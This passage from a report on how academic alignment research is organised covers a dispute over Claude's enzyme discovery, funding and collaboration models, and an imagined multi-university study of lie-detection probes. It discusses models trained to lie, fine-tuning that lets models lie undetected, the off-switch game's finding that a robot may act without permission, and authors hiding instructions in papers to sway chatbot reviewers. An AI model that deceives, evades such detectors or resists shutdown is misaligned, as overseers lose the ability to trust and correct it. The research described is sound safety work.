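Trust between academics and a company can also break down when they have no research agreement. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Over 21 hours, about 950 Claude agents had searched sequence data for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out a family of these enzymes that sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes, but nobody knows what the new system does. Anthropic said Claude had needed "only high-level direction from our scientists".

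Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the team had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre told Anadolu Agency, in an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), that Claude could also access some of the team's Google Drive files and Slack messages. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

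Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It said that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Mestre's claim was more careful than Sabah's headline, which described a "stolen" discovery. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he called the two results "essentially the same finding" but did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he couldn't prove that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

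Anthropic has published some evidence for its account. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agents' session records show Claude noticing the repeats while reading the DNA itself. The researchers also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes it more plausible that Claude spotted the pattern without having read about it, but it doesn't show what was in the training data, and all six authors work at Anthropic. Outsiders can't compare the finding with Mestre's because his work is still unpublished.

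The two sides disagree less about human help than the headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny points out that, according to the technical report, the agents ran the first search alone but Anthropic's scientists directed the later analysis. Dario Amodei said that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Mestre objected that experts had also chosen a narrow problem and prepared the data. He would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had not used his work.

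Because Anthropic published first, the Copenhagen team lost much of the credit for its discovery, whether or not anyone had used its data. That was enough to end the team's trust in Claude. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre decided to stop using Claude despite the company's denial. It also mentions a mathematician who alleged that OpenAI's models had used his work without credit.

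Mestre wants AI companies to ask for explicit consent before training on researchers' material and to keep that material separate from training data. He also wants researchers to be able to check which connected services an AI agent can open. A university could write similar terms into a research contract, along with a ban on company staff reading the research group's prompts and drafts.

Alignment researchers have a particular reason to ask for such terms. A group may use Claude to write the code for a study of whether Claude deceives people, and so give its unpublished evidence to the company it is investigating. A group without a contract can keep its most sensitive drafts out of the company's tools, or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

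## Forms of joint work among academic groups

Academic groups that work only with each other avoid the hardest clauses in a company contract, because none of the groups has a product launch to protect. They still have to agree on what to study and find funding. Some have written a common list of problems. Others have set up a permanent centre, relied on a shared funder or opened a project to anyone who wanted to join.

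### Shared research agendas

The easiest way to coordinate is to write down the open questions. Specialists draft the parts they know, combine them into one document and hope that other groups take up the questions. Nobody has to share data or promise further work.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Usman Anwar, David Krueger and about 40 co-authors, most of them academics, describes 18 challenges and poses more than 200 research questions. Some are scientific, such as how a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt, and others concern training methods or effects on society. Students with no supervisor in the field could find questions in the list that were narrow enough for a thesis. It is now partly out of date because the group wrote it before companies trained models to reason at length.

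The first Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference where more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, discussed research priorities. They divided the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. They also looked for topics where rival companies and countries would benefit from cooperating. A new edition followed in 2026. A list that so many people can endorse covers most of the field, so it gives a professor with two students little help in deciding what to do first.

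François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, describe a smaller meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. Twelve people spent six weeks writing a 40-page briefing paper, and more than 45 then met to discuss it. They chose five research directions:

- giving affected communities more say
- building content filters that can keep up with new systems
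- developing shared safety tools
- making AI agents safer
- classifying a wider range of harms

The results contributed to the French government's AI summit in February 2025. Only the work on agents is close to alignment research, so a new student following the Columbia list would go in quite a different direction from one following the Singapore list.

Company researchers can join this kind of project fairly easily. The Columbia paper has 20 named authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, who could offer opinions on priorities without revealing anything about unreleased models.

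An agenda provides no funding and assigns no tasks, so it may change very little. Nobody seems to have counted how many of Anwar's 200 questions researchers have answered. Even a high count would be weak evidence that the agenda had an effect, since researchers would have studied some of the questions anyway.

### A centre with several campuses

A permanent centre can keep people working on the same problem for years. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had co-investigators at Cornell and the University of Michigan from the start. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, which had paid for the centre's launch, recommended a grant of about $11.4 million to support it for another five years. At such a centre, researchers on different campuses can share visitors, students and an annual workshop without writing a new grant proposal for each paper.

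*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), one of the centre's best-known results, shows why a machine might let people turn it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has an 80 percent chance of doing its owner 10 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an owner who knows whether the action is good will allow it if it is and switch the robot off if it isn't. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so a robot that is unsure what its owner wants does best by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off.

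The result depends on how good the owner's judgment is. If the owner is wrong with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth only 8 − 12*e*. If the owner is wrong more than a third of the time, the robot does better by acting without permission.

This kind of theory needs very little computing, but it needs people who can argue about definitions for months. The paper and the centre's other early landmark, on how a robot can learn a person's goals by cooperating with them, each had four authors, all at Berkeley. These two papers are stronger evidence for putting people in one building than for joining several campuses, though the links to Cornell and Michigan may have helped in other ways.

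A centre also depends on a few professors, and companies can hire them. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote both papers, went to Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead work on AI safety and alignment. The move may have helped DeepMind apply the centre's ideas, but it also made one of the centre's senior researchers subject to a company's publication rules. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on both papers, stayed in academia and now runs a group at MIT.

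### One funder and sixty projects

A funder can coordinate groups that have never met by choosing which questions to fund. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* let applicants to the Alignment Project study either how to prevent an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, or how to design systems that don't try. Applicants chose their own methods, so an economist and a physicist could work on the same question without first learning each other's field.

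The fund opened to applications on July 30, 2025, and closed on September 10, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 it announced 60 awards, so about one applicant in thirteen succeeded. The average grant was around £450,000.

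Dirk Bergemann, who helped write the contract template for companies and universities, won a grant with Stephen Morris of MIT and others. They are using the economics of incentives to study how people can control AI systems, including whether making a system forget things helps. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome is easier to predict. At the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, three lead researchers are studying whether models can detect when someone is testing them. Their grant pays for five people to work on this full time for two years.

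These sums are large for the field. The UK fund launched with the equivalent of about $20 million, while Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Grantees can also receive computing power and advice from the institute's alignment researchers, which helps newcomers from other fields.

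But awarding sixty grants doesn't ensure that the groups collaborate. A funder can introduce people to each other and avoid paying two groups for the same experiment, but each group still has its own project to finish and papers to write. Grants are also short and hard to plan around. Applicants waited more than five months between the deadline and the awards. The institute then promised a second round for summer 2026, but the UK government's page for the fund later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though other academic grants were expected. A doctorate usually takes longer than the two years the ELLIS grant covers.

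Choosing the judges is difficult too, because the field is so small that a funder that excluded everyone connected to an applicant would have few experts left. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the fund's advisory board, which includes Yoshua Bengio and a scientist at Google DeepMind. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, won one of the grants. The reviewers and the moderation board may have kept Bengio's two roles separate, and LawZero was an obvious candidate in any case.

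### Solving a problem in public

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could prove a theorem together in public. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in many dimensions. For any fixed share of the board's squares, however small, a set containing that share must include a complete line if the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians already had a proof, but Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

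Anyone could comment, and Gowers asked people to post ideas as soon as they had them, even half-formed ones, rather than work on them alone. Within 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 substantive comments and found the main steps of a proof, which they published under the name D.H.J. Polymath. Being scooped was less of a worry than usual, because a dated public comment shows who had an idea first.

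A later Polymath project worked on gaps between prime numbers. In 2013 Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are no more than 70 million apart. The project reduced this to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, working independently, reached 600 with a different method. He then joined the project, which brought the figure down to 246. A public page showed the current record, and participants who improved one part of the argument could pass the result to those working on the next.

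Other Polymath projects got stuck, including one that spent months on a problem Paul Erdős had posed about sequences of plus and minus ones. Terence Tao solved the problem in 2015, using a simplification the project had found and a suggestion from a commenter on his blog. A conventional group might not have published its failed attempt, leaving Tao unable to use it.

Alignment theorists could copy this method when they have a precisely defined problem and a way to recognise progress. The off-switch problem would qualify, since anyone can check whether a new assumption breaks the proof. The method would not suit the question of how people can supervise a system more capable than themselves, because participants would first have to agree on what counts as an answer. Junior researchers may also hesitate to spend months on a paper that appears under a collective name.

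### A thousand people and one model

BigScience applied mass collaboration to a much more expensive task, an attempt to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language model projects, including BigScience. BigScience's organisers first invited 200 to 300 people, then made an open call, and eventually had more than 1,000 contributors from over 250 organisations. Working groups handled areas such as data and model design, and a French public supercomputer supplied the computing power.

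The result, released in July 2022, was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that could write in 46 human languages. Stanford researchers who compared language models on English tests later that year ranked it below the original GPT-3, although BLOOM's training was spread over many more languages. The project also produced data and software that other groups reused, and some of its contributors later joined AI companies such as Mistral and Cohere.

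BigScience was less decentralised than its size suggests. Hugging Face, the company that coordinated it, had between 12 and 45 people working on it full time. Only its staff dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. Still, a developer from EleutherAI, another open project, thought BigScience had relied too much on committees, which needed a lot of time and work to reach compromises. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a large project can have a central authority and still make decisions slowly.

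The other projects in the study also left the main training run to a small team. A developer at SpeakLeash, which builds Polish models, said it would be inefficient to involve 300 people in training. A developer at the nonprofit Ai2 said it has to agree on collaborations before work starts, because a new partner can change which experiments the team needs to run. Outsiders may also lack permission to use the servers.

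Late changes are especially harmful when a training run is expensive. OpenGPT-X, a consortium of ten German organisations, used 800,000 hours of chip time to train one model, which would cost $1.6 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. Two groups that disagree about a proof can each try their own idea at little cost, but if they disagree about the training data, someone has to choose or the project must pay for two runs. OpenGPT-X assigned each partner a task in its grant agreement. The Technical University of Dresden, for example, was responsible for evaluation.

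Volunteers mostly seem to leave for reasons that the project can't control. A developer from Masakhane, a network for research on African languages, said that people moved on when their jobs or lives changed, so the network decided to hire a community manager. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group said that many open AI projects last only a month or two. A volunteer who takes a term off may come back to find that everyone has switched to another model. The Masakhane developer also recommended asking contributors how they want to be credited or paid, because people who feel exploited are less likely to stay.

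That evidence comes from a few interviews with developers who had not quit. Linåker and colleagues also chose mainly successful, well-known projects, so they may have missed the most common reasons for failure. Developers hardly mentioned safety, which the researchers found striking, so using the findings to plan an alignment project takes some extrapolation.

Open projects can benefit greatly from people who each contribute only a little. SpeakLeash has about 100 active members on its chat server and more than 3,500 who mostly read, but its community gave over 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic text. Aya, a project of Cohere's nonprofit research arm covering 101 languages, had more than 3,000 contributors. Its organizers held the same meeting in four time zones and found that speakers of neglected languages were especially keen to help.

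### Which form suits which question

Volunteers can help most when they can finish a piece of work without waiting for anyone else, so testing models is much easier to share than training them.

| Question | Suitable form | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| When will a machine let people switch it off? | A centre, or a Polymath project if the problem is exact | Few alignment problems are exact enough |
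| How does a model represent a lie? | Small groups using the same open models and tools | The answer may not apply to closed models |
| How often do models deceive users, in many languages? | An open project with a small core team | Companies may train on public tests |
| Does removing stories about villains from the training data prevent misbehaviour? | A consortium with one plan and reserved computing | A late change can waste the whole run |

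Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs careful experiments but not necessarily a large team. Groups can collaborate without knowing each other if they release what they make. When Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, other researchers no longer had to train their own. Shared services for inspecting models can also save them the cost of hardware.

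Ai2 benefited from this kind of indirect help after releasing a model with its training data. Sander Land and Max Bartolo were studying "glitch tokens", odd pieces of text that make models fail in unpredictable but repeatable ways. They traced some of these failures to tokens that rarely appeared in the training data, an explanation that is much easier to check when the data are public. Ai2's developers told Linåker and colleagues that the finding led them to a line of research that improved their later models. Nobody had to negotiate an agreement, but an outsider could not have done the same check on a company model with secret training data.

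EleutherAI maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, free software that runs the same tests on different models so that researchers can compare the results. Outsiders can add tests, but a core team makes the final decisions because thousands of people use the program and a careless change could break their work. An alignment group could divide the work of collecting scenarios about deception in the same way, with native speakers writing them in languages the core team doesn't know. It might keep some scenarios private so that companies can't train their models to pass them, though outside groups could then check less of the work.

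The villain experiment, which the Bonn group did not run, requires training at least two models from scratch, one with the stories and one without. A few universities could afford this with small models. At a larger scale, the groups would need to agree on the data, tests and budget in advance, as OpenGPT-X did. A thousand volunteers could help label the stories, but they shouldn't all vote on the training method.

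### Is the field too closed?

Much alignment work never goes through formal peer review, and Transformer argues that this has helped to make the field insular. Many of its researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, know one another socially and depend on the same few donors. They can exchange ideas quickly, though they may also make the same mistakes.

Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic conferences and "rediscover" existing methods. A group of researchers has also compared work on scheming to the ape-language studies of about 50 years ago, in which researchers were so keen to find language in apes that they read too much into the animals' signs. The group thinks that people who already worry about rogue AI may interpret a model's behaviour just as generously. It wants stronger evidence of scheming because it takes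 the danger seriously.

Online forums are also partly closed. Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, but authors need the trust of existing members to join, and a job in alignment research isn't enough. David Krueger wrote in 2023 that some academics look down on LessWrong because of the confident, poorly supported claims they find there. A good result posted on the forum may therefore never reach the people best able to find its flaws.

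Defenders of fast publication reply that journals and conferences are too slow. The *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* at AAAI, a large AI conference, set a deadline of August 1, 2025, for full papers and scheduled final decisions for November 8. This gap of a little over three months is about the minimum that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave. A company can release a new model in that time. Jacob Hilton, who now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

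Formal review is also often poor. It is unpaid and tedious, and some overworked academics have handed the job to ChatGPT. The ICML conference condemned this practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a chatbot. Adam Gleave, founder of the nonprofit FAR.AI, pointed out that by the time a conference takes place, most people have already seen its important papers online.

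The delay caused by peer review is a good reason to post a paper before review, but a weak reason to skip review. Most machine learning researchers already post a preprint and submit the same paper to a conference. Researchers outside academia gave Krueger reasons that had little to do with slow journals. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write one.

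The criticism may also be becoming less accurate. Readers who replied to Transformer's article said that it described the field of a few years ago and that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, now publish at major conferences. One doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. These readers gave no evidence, and some had a stake in the field. But the safety papers at leading machine learning conferences show that some of the work goes through peer review, though many of them are not about alignment. The Alignment Project's grants to economists and physicists should also bring in people with no ties to the old community.

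### A journal that pays its reviewers

In 2026, a group of researchers announced a new journal meant to combine the speed of a forum with the scrutiny of peer review. On October 22, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was open for submissions. It focuses on the field's scientific foundations, such as the theory of agents and of how models learn. Conferences often have trouble finding reviewers for this kind of work, which rarely produces the benchmark scores they tend to reward.

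The Alignment Journal pays reviewers and credits them for their work. According to its website, they earn a bonus for finishing early. Each accepted paper comes with a summary from the review of its main contribution and weaknesses. Editors also use language models for routine jobs such as finding suitable reviewers and catching simple errors. The founders hope eventually to publish papers within about a month of submission.

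*An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies*, an earlier post by the journal's team, describes what they see as flaws in the alternatives. Workshops are expensive to attend and don't provide the formal publications that academics need for promotion. Online comments are fast, but usually only the most popular posts get a thorough expert review. A doctoral student whose careful proof gets three forum comments has little to show a hiring committee, and publication in a recognised journal would help.

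Paying reviewers should make them faster, but it won't make the field less insular if the editors keep choosing their friends as reviewers. The editors have recruited some people from outside the usual circle. The senior board includes the philosopher Seth Lazar and Andrew Saxe, who studies learning in brains and machines. The advisers include the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman and people from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope* gives the senior editors authority over scholarly decisions and appeals, while two managing editors run operations. Critics can judge the journal partly by how often its reviewers come from outside alignment research.

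It is too early to know whether the journal will be as fast or as rigorous as its founders hope. They admitted at the start that it could waste researchers' time or become another contest for status. Donors fund it, so it could also come to depend on the same few people as the rest of the field. There are no plans to publish replications of experiments at first, so academics will have as little reason as before to check one another's results. Company researchers can submit papers too, but their employers must still approve publication and can impose a six-month embargo, which the journal's one-month decision time doesn't shorten.

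## Running a project across several universities

Groups at different universities can usually start working together without asking permission. They then have to divide the work, keep one another informed and follow each university's rules, which takes time that a group in one building can spend on research.

### What coordination costs

In a 2005 study summarised in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler examined how working across disciplines and universities affected 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects that spanned more disciplines reported as many good results as the rest, but projects that spanned more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer. Bringing distant researchers together in person helped only slightly.

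Cummings and Kiesler examined 491 projects in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (2007). Projects whose investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared knowledge tended to produce more knowledge, tools and trained students. Projects with more universities coordinated less in these ways and achieved less, and the lack of coordination statistically explained the difference in outcomes. But this wasn't an experiment, and teams that coordinated well may also have had better leaders or easier problems.

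In 2008 Cummings and Kiesler studied 3,911 pairs of collaborators. Pairs who had already done a project together worked more closely, and distance harmed them less. Groups that have never met might therefore benefit from writing a small paper together before applying for a large grant.

Distance still seems to make breakthroughs less likely, despite better technology. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. Teams spread across cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place, whatever their field, period or size. Members of the spread-out teams mostly collaborated on late, technical tasks. Testing an existing method consists largely of such tasks, so it should suit distant groups better than inventing a new one.

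University rules add further delays. One researcher told Cummings and Kiesler that a project needed to move equipment from one university to another, but accounting rules and legal barriers prevented it. Cummings (2010) listed other differences between universities that could matter, including ethics procedures, overhead charges, teaching calendars and the journals that count towards promotion.

### Choosing the question and dividing the work

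An imaginary project shows where these costs arise. Groups in California, Texas, Canada and England want to know whether a method for detecting deception works across several open-weight models. The California group built the method, which uses a linear probe. The probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe flags the model's answer as a lie.

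Researchers would need to test more than one model. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), a real project by four authors at four institutions, tested probes on Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but were right 70 to 80 percent of the time on models with more than 7 billion and over 90 percent of the time on versions trained to reason.

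In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested several lie detectors on 31 open-weight models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.5. A probe based on a method from Apollo Research scored from 0.64 to 0.95, depending on the model.

The groups can't simply move a trained probe from one model to another, because the models' activations differ in number and meaning. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a study that trained a separate probe for each of four models. The groups therefore decide to test the method for making a probe, by checking whether a probe retrained on each of five models can catch at least 80 percent of unfamiliar kinds of lies while flagging no more than 1 percent of honest answers.

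Next they have to define a lie. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite, so a model that sincerely adopts a role may not be lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its usual role as an assistant. If a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, that could be a lie under the second definition but not the first. The groups need to choose one definition before they collect data, or those in Texas and Canada may label the same transcript differently.

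Collaborators also have to choose which kinds of lie to test detectors on. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo-style probe's median score fell from 0.85 on models told to lie to 0.52 on models trained to lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, especially when the lie can't be identified from the transcript alone.

A project should test every model on every type of lie. The four-model study had data on three extra types of lie for Llama, but on only one of them for Gemma and only the other two for Mistral and Qwen. Because no extra type covered all four models, it is hard to tell whether a difficulty comes from the model or from the type of lie.

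The groups divide the work as follows.

| Group | Main task |
|---|---|
| California | Writes down the method and trains the probes |
| Texas | Writes the scenarios and checks which answers are lies |
| Canada | Runs the models and stores their answers and activations |
| England | Repeats the study without using California's code |

One named person is responsible for each task, and one coordinator keeps the schedule. Coordination gets harder quickly as partners join, because doubling the number of groups from four to eight raises the number of pairs that might need to talk from six to 28. The members meet in person at the start to agree on the research question and the definition of a lie, then do most of the technical work remotely.

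### Registering the plan

Before running the main test, the groups preregister it by publicly recording their hypotheses and analysis plan. Otherwise they could try many versions and report only the best. If a useless probe had a 5 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it would have a 64 percent chance of passing at least one. Trying a probe on five layers of a model with four ways of setting the threshold already makes 20 versions. Their results would be related, so the true chance would be lower than 64 percent.

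*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. Its simulation tested whether language models show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template record the exact version of each model, the full prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for discarding answers. They also record how many prompts and models they tried while preparing the study. The groups can explore the data afterwards, but they have to label what they find as exploratory.

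The plan should include tests for misleading patterns. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that some probes detect disobedience instead of lies. They asked models questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told them to answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that tracked obedience would prefer the wrong answer. They built similar tests for probes that track how likely an answer is or whether it matches a character's beliefs. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. Their new probe passed all three, but other groups have not yet run their own tests on it.

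Open-weight models are a problem for preregistration because anyone can run the experiment privately before registering it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They took two tasks with no real effect and deliberately tuned their settings to produce a false one. About 73 percent of the settings that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next. In their own preregistered test, six of seven failed.

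The four groups could add a sixth model in this way. But if the detector failed on that model, they wouldn't immediately know whether they had tuned the detector too closely to the first five or whether the new model represented lies differently.

Preregistration is most convincing when the result contradicts the researchers' prediction. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of a Gemma model's activations, found the opposite of what it predicted, and anyone can check in its public records that the plan came before the data. But *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, and that AI venues don't require it. A group racing to publish therefore has little reason to preregister unless its partners or funder insist.

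### Sharing code and repeating the result

The groups keep their code in one shared repository that records every change and who made it. Someone from another group checks each important change. The groups also store the models' raw answers, so they don't have to rerun everything if they later disagree about labels. They keep the repository private until they have screened the results for hazards, because deleting a file from the latest version doesn't remove it from the history.

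Cooney and colleagues' work shows why outside researchers should retest a lie detector. Apollo's researchers had reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of harmless answers. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe from the written description and could not reproduce that result. They then found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, while the described method scored whole answers. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies on a role-playing test.

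Cooney and colleagues could find the discrepancy because Apollo had released its code. They were developing a rival probe, so they had some stake in the result, but anyone can check the correction. In the imaginary project, the English group first writes its own program from California's description, then compares the two programs. If it had started with California's code, it might have copied the same mistake.

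England should also test different model families. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an apparent difference between models trained to deceive through rewards and models instructed to deceive, but the difference did not reappear in matched models from other families.

Such checks may be rare in alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person assessed it. The measure is also harsh, because a paper can't cite replications that appear after it, as they usually do. Still, checking other people's work earns academics little credit, so the English group needs a promise of full authorship whether or not it confirms the result.

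### Agreeing on credit

Authorship is easiest to discuss before anyone knows which part of the project will succeed. *A Platform (Authorships.org) for the Objective Qualification and Order of Academic Authorship* describes six collaborators on a clinical study who agreed that each of them deserved to be an author but did not agree at all on the order, partly because they misjudged how much work the others had done. *What senior academics can do to support reproducible and open research* cites surveys in which 40 percent of early-career researchers said others had received credit for their work.

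*Ten simple rules for collaboratively writing a multi-authored paper* recommends agreeing early on what someone has to do to become an author. The groups can use CRediT, a standard list of roles such as writing software, collecting data and drafting the paper, but it won't calculate the order of authors. *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool*, which draws on disputes at the US National Institutes of Health, concludes that a points system isn't feasible because contributions depend too much on context.

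Splitting a project into two papers can let a student at each university lead one. *Ten simple rules for computational biologists collaborating with wet lab researchers* describes a common arrangement in which each side leads the paper closest to its own work. A Texas student could be first author of a paper on the scenarios, and a California student could lead the paper on the detector. Each paper would also state who did what, as Cooney and colleagues' paper does.

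Gadlin and Jessar, who handled disputes at the NIH, call such agreements scientific "prenuptials". They admit that written agreements go against the informal habits of science, but say they have seen the damage when enthusiastic collaborators don't discuss the terms first. NIH's *Collaboration Agreement Generic* advises teams to revisit the agreement when their membership changes.

Halfway through the project, the Texas student accepts a job at an AI company. Under the agreement, the student remains first author of the scenario paper if the work is mostly done, and otherwise shares first authorship with whoever finishes it. The student hands over notes and passwords before leaving. The student should also list the project as earlier work in the new employment contract and get written permission to help finish the paper. Without these steps, the company might claim ownership of later improvements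 or put the draft through its publication review.

Suppose four university groups have registered a joint study of five models, and another team then publishes a similar test on two of them. The four groups can still contribute tests of three new models and an independent replication, and their registration shows that they planned the study before the other paper appeared. They can quickly post a preprint that presents their work as a broader test, and some journals welcome a second study submitted soon after the first. The students may still lose some of the credit they hoped for, so the groups should agree in advance on when to publish early with fewer models.

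### Ownership, grants and security checks

When research groups at four universities work together, they deal with four technology transfer offices, which manage patents and licences and may claim what the universities' researchers invent. The rules differ, and a student without a university salary may own work that a paid colleague would not. The groups should ask all four offices to approve the same open-source licence before they write much code. If one office later wants a European patent, it can delay a release that the other three have approved, because it normally has to apply before the method becomes public. US law generally gives inventors a year to apply after they disclose it.

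When one university receives the grant and pays the others, it usually has to pass on the funder's rules about spending, data and reporting. If the project pays people to judge whether answers are lies, it may also need ethics approval. American universities in the same federally funded study generally have to use a single ethics board, but the Canadian and English groups may still need approval from their own boards.

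Governments also check who takes part. US applicants for federal grants must disclose foreign jobs and funding, and universities with large federal research budgets must run research security programmes. Canada's federal funders refuse grants for work that advances certain sensitive technologies, including some AI, if a researcher on the project has ties to an institution on a government list. Britain requires some foreign researchers in technical fields to get clearance before applying for a visa. In some countries, these checks may delay a new student by months.

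Export controls restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. In the United States they can also apply inside a laboratory, because showing controlled technology to a foreign student may count as exporting it to the student's country. Most university research is exempt as fundamental research. This exemption covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as the researchers haven't accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons.

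A university can lose the exemption if a sponsor has the right to veto papers, though the usual brief sponsor review is allowed. A professor's emailed promise to let a sponsor approve each paper could have the same effect as a veto, even if the official contract doesn't include it. A university that loses the exemption may still not need a licence. That depends on the technology, the country and the recipient, and much ordinary research software can go to most countries without one.

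The exemption covers research results but not everything the researchers use. Sending a server with advanced chips abroad may need a licence even if the experiment is fundamental research. Secret technical information from a company may also remain subject to export controls. Weights that anyone can download generally count as published, which is another advantage of open-weight models. The English group must follow British rules, whose exemption for basic scientific research is narrower and may not cover work with a practical aim.

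### Screening hazardous findings

While testing the detector, the Texas group finds that fine-tuning on 200 examples makes all five models lie undetected. The result would help people who rely on the detector, but the examples would also help someone build a deceptive chatbot.

All four groups need to decide together what to release. If each could publish alone, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking the examples safe, the chance that at least one would publish them would be 34 percent. But if every group had a veto, one overcautious group could suppress a harmless result.

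Navaie proposes a committee of at least three members: the project's lead researcher, a safety reviewer independent of the study and an outside expert on the subject. Before restricting anything, the committee would have to write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether removing some details would prevent it. It would also have to choose a level of disclosure and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

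Navaie's four levels are full publication, publication with dangerous details removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. The committee could publish the detector's failure rate and report that fine-tuning defeated it, but give the 200 examples only to researchers who agree to protect them. It might review the decision after six months, or sooner if someone builds a detector that resists the attack. Navaie sets no standard period, and a fixed one would make little sense because a company can repair its own chatbot, but nobody can repair every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

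A public log would record what kind of material the committee withheld, who signed the decision and when they would review it. Anyone could appeal, and at least half of the new committee hearing the appeal would have to be people who took no part in the first decision. This would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for hiding an embarrassing result. The procedure is still a proposal, and small groups may struggle to find qualified outsiders willing to sign such decisions.

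Withholding the examples also removes them from the fundamental research exemption to export controls, which doesn't cover results that researchers decide to keep restricted. The Texas group should therefore ask its export office before sending them to England, even though it could have published them without asking.

### When to publish and when to hold back

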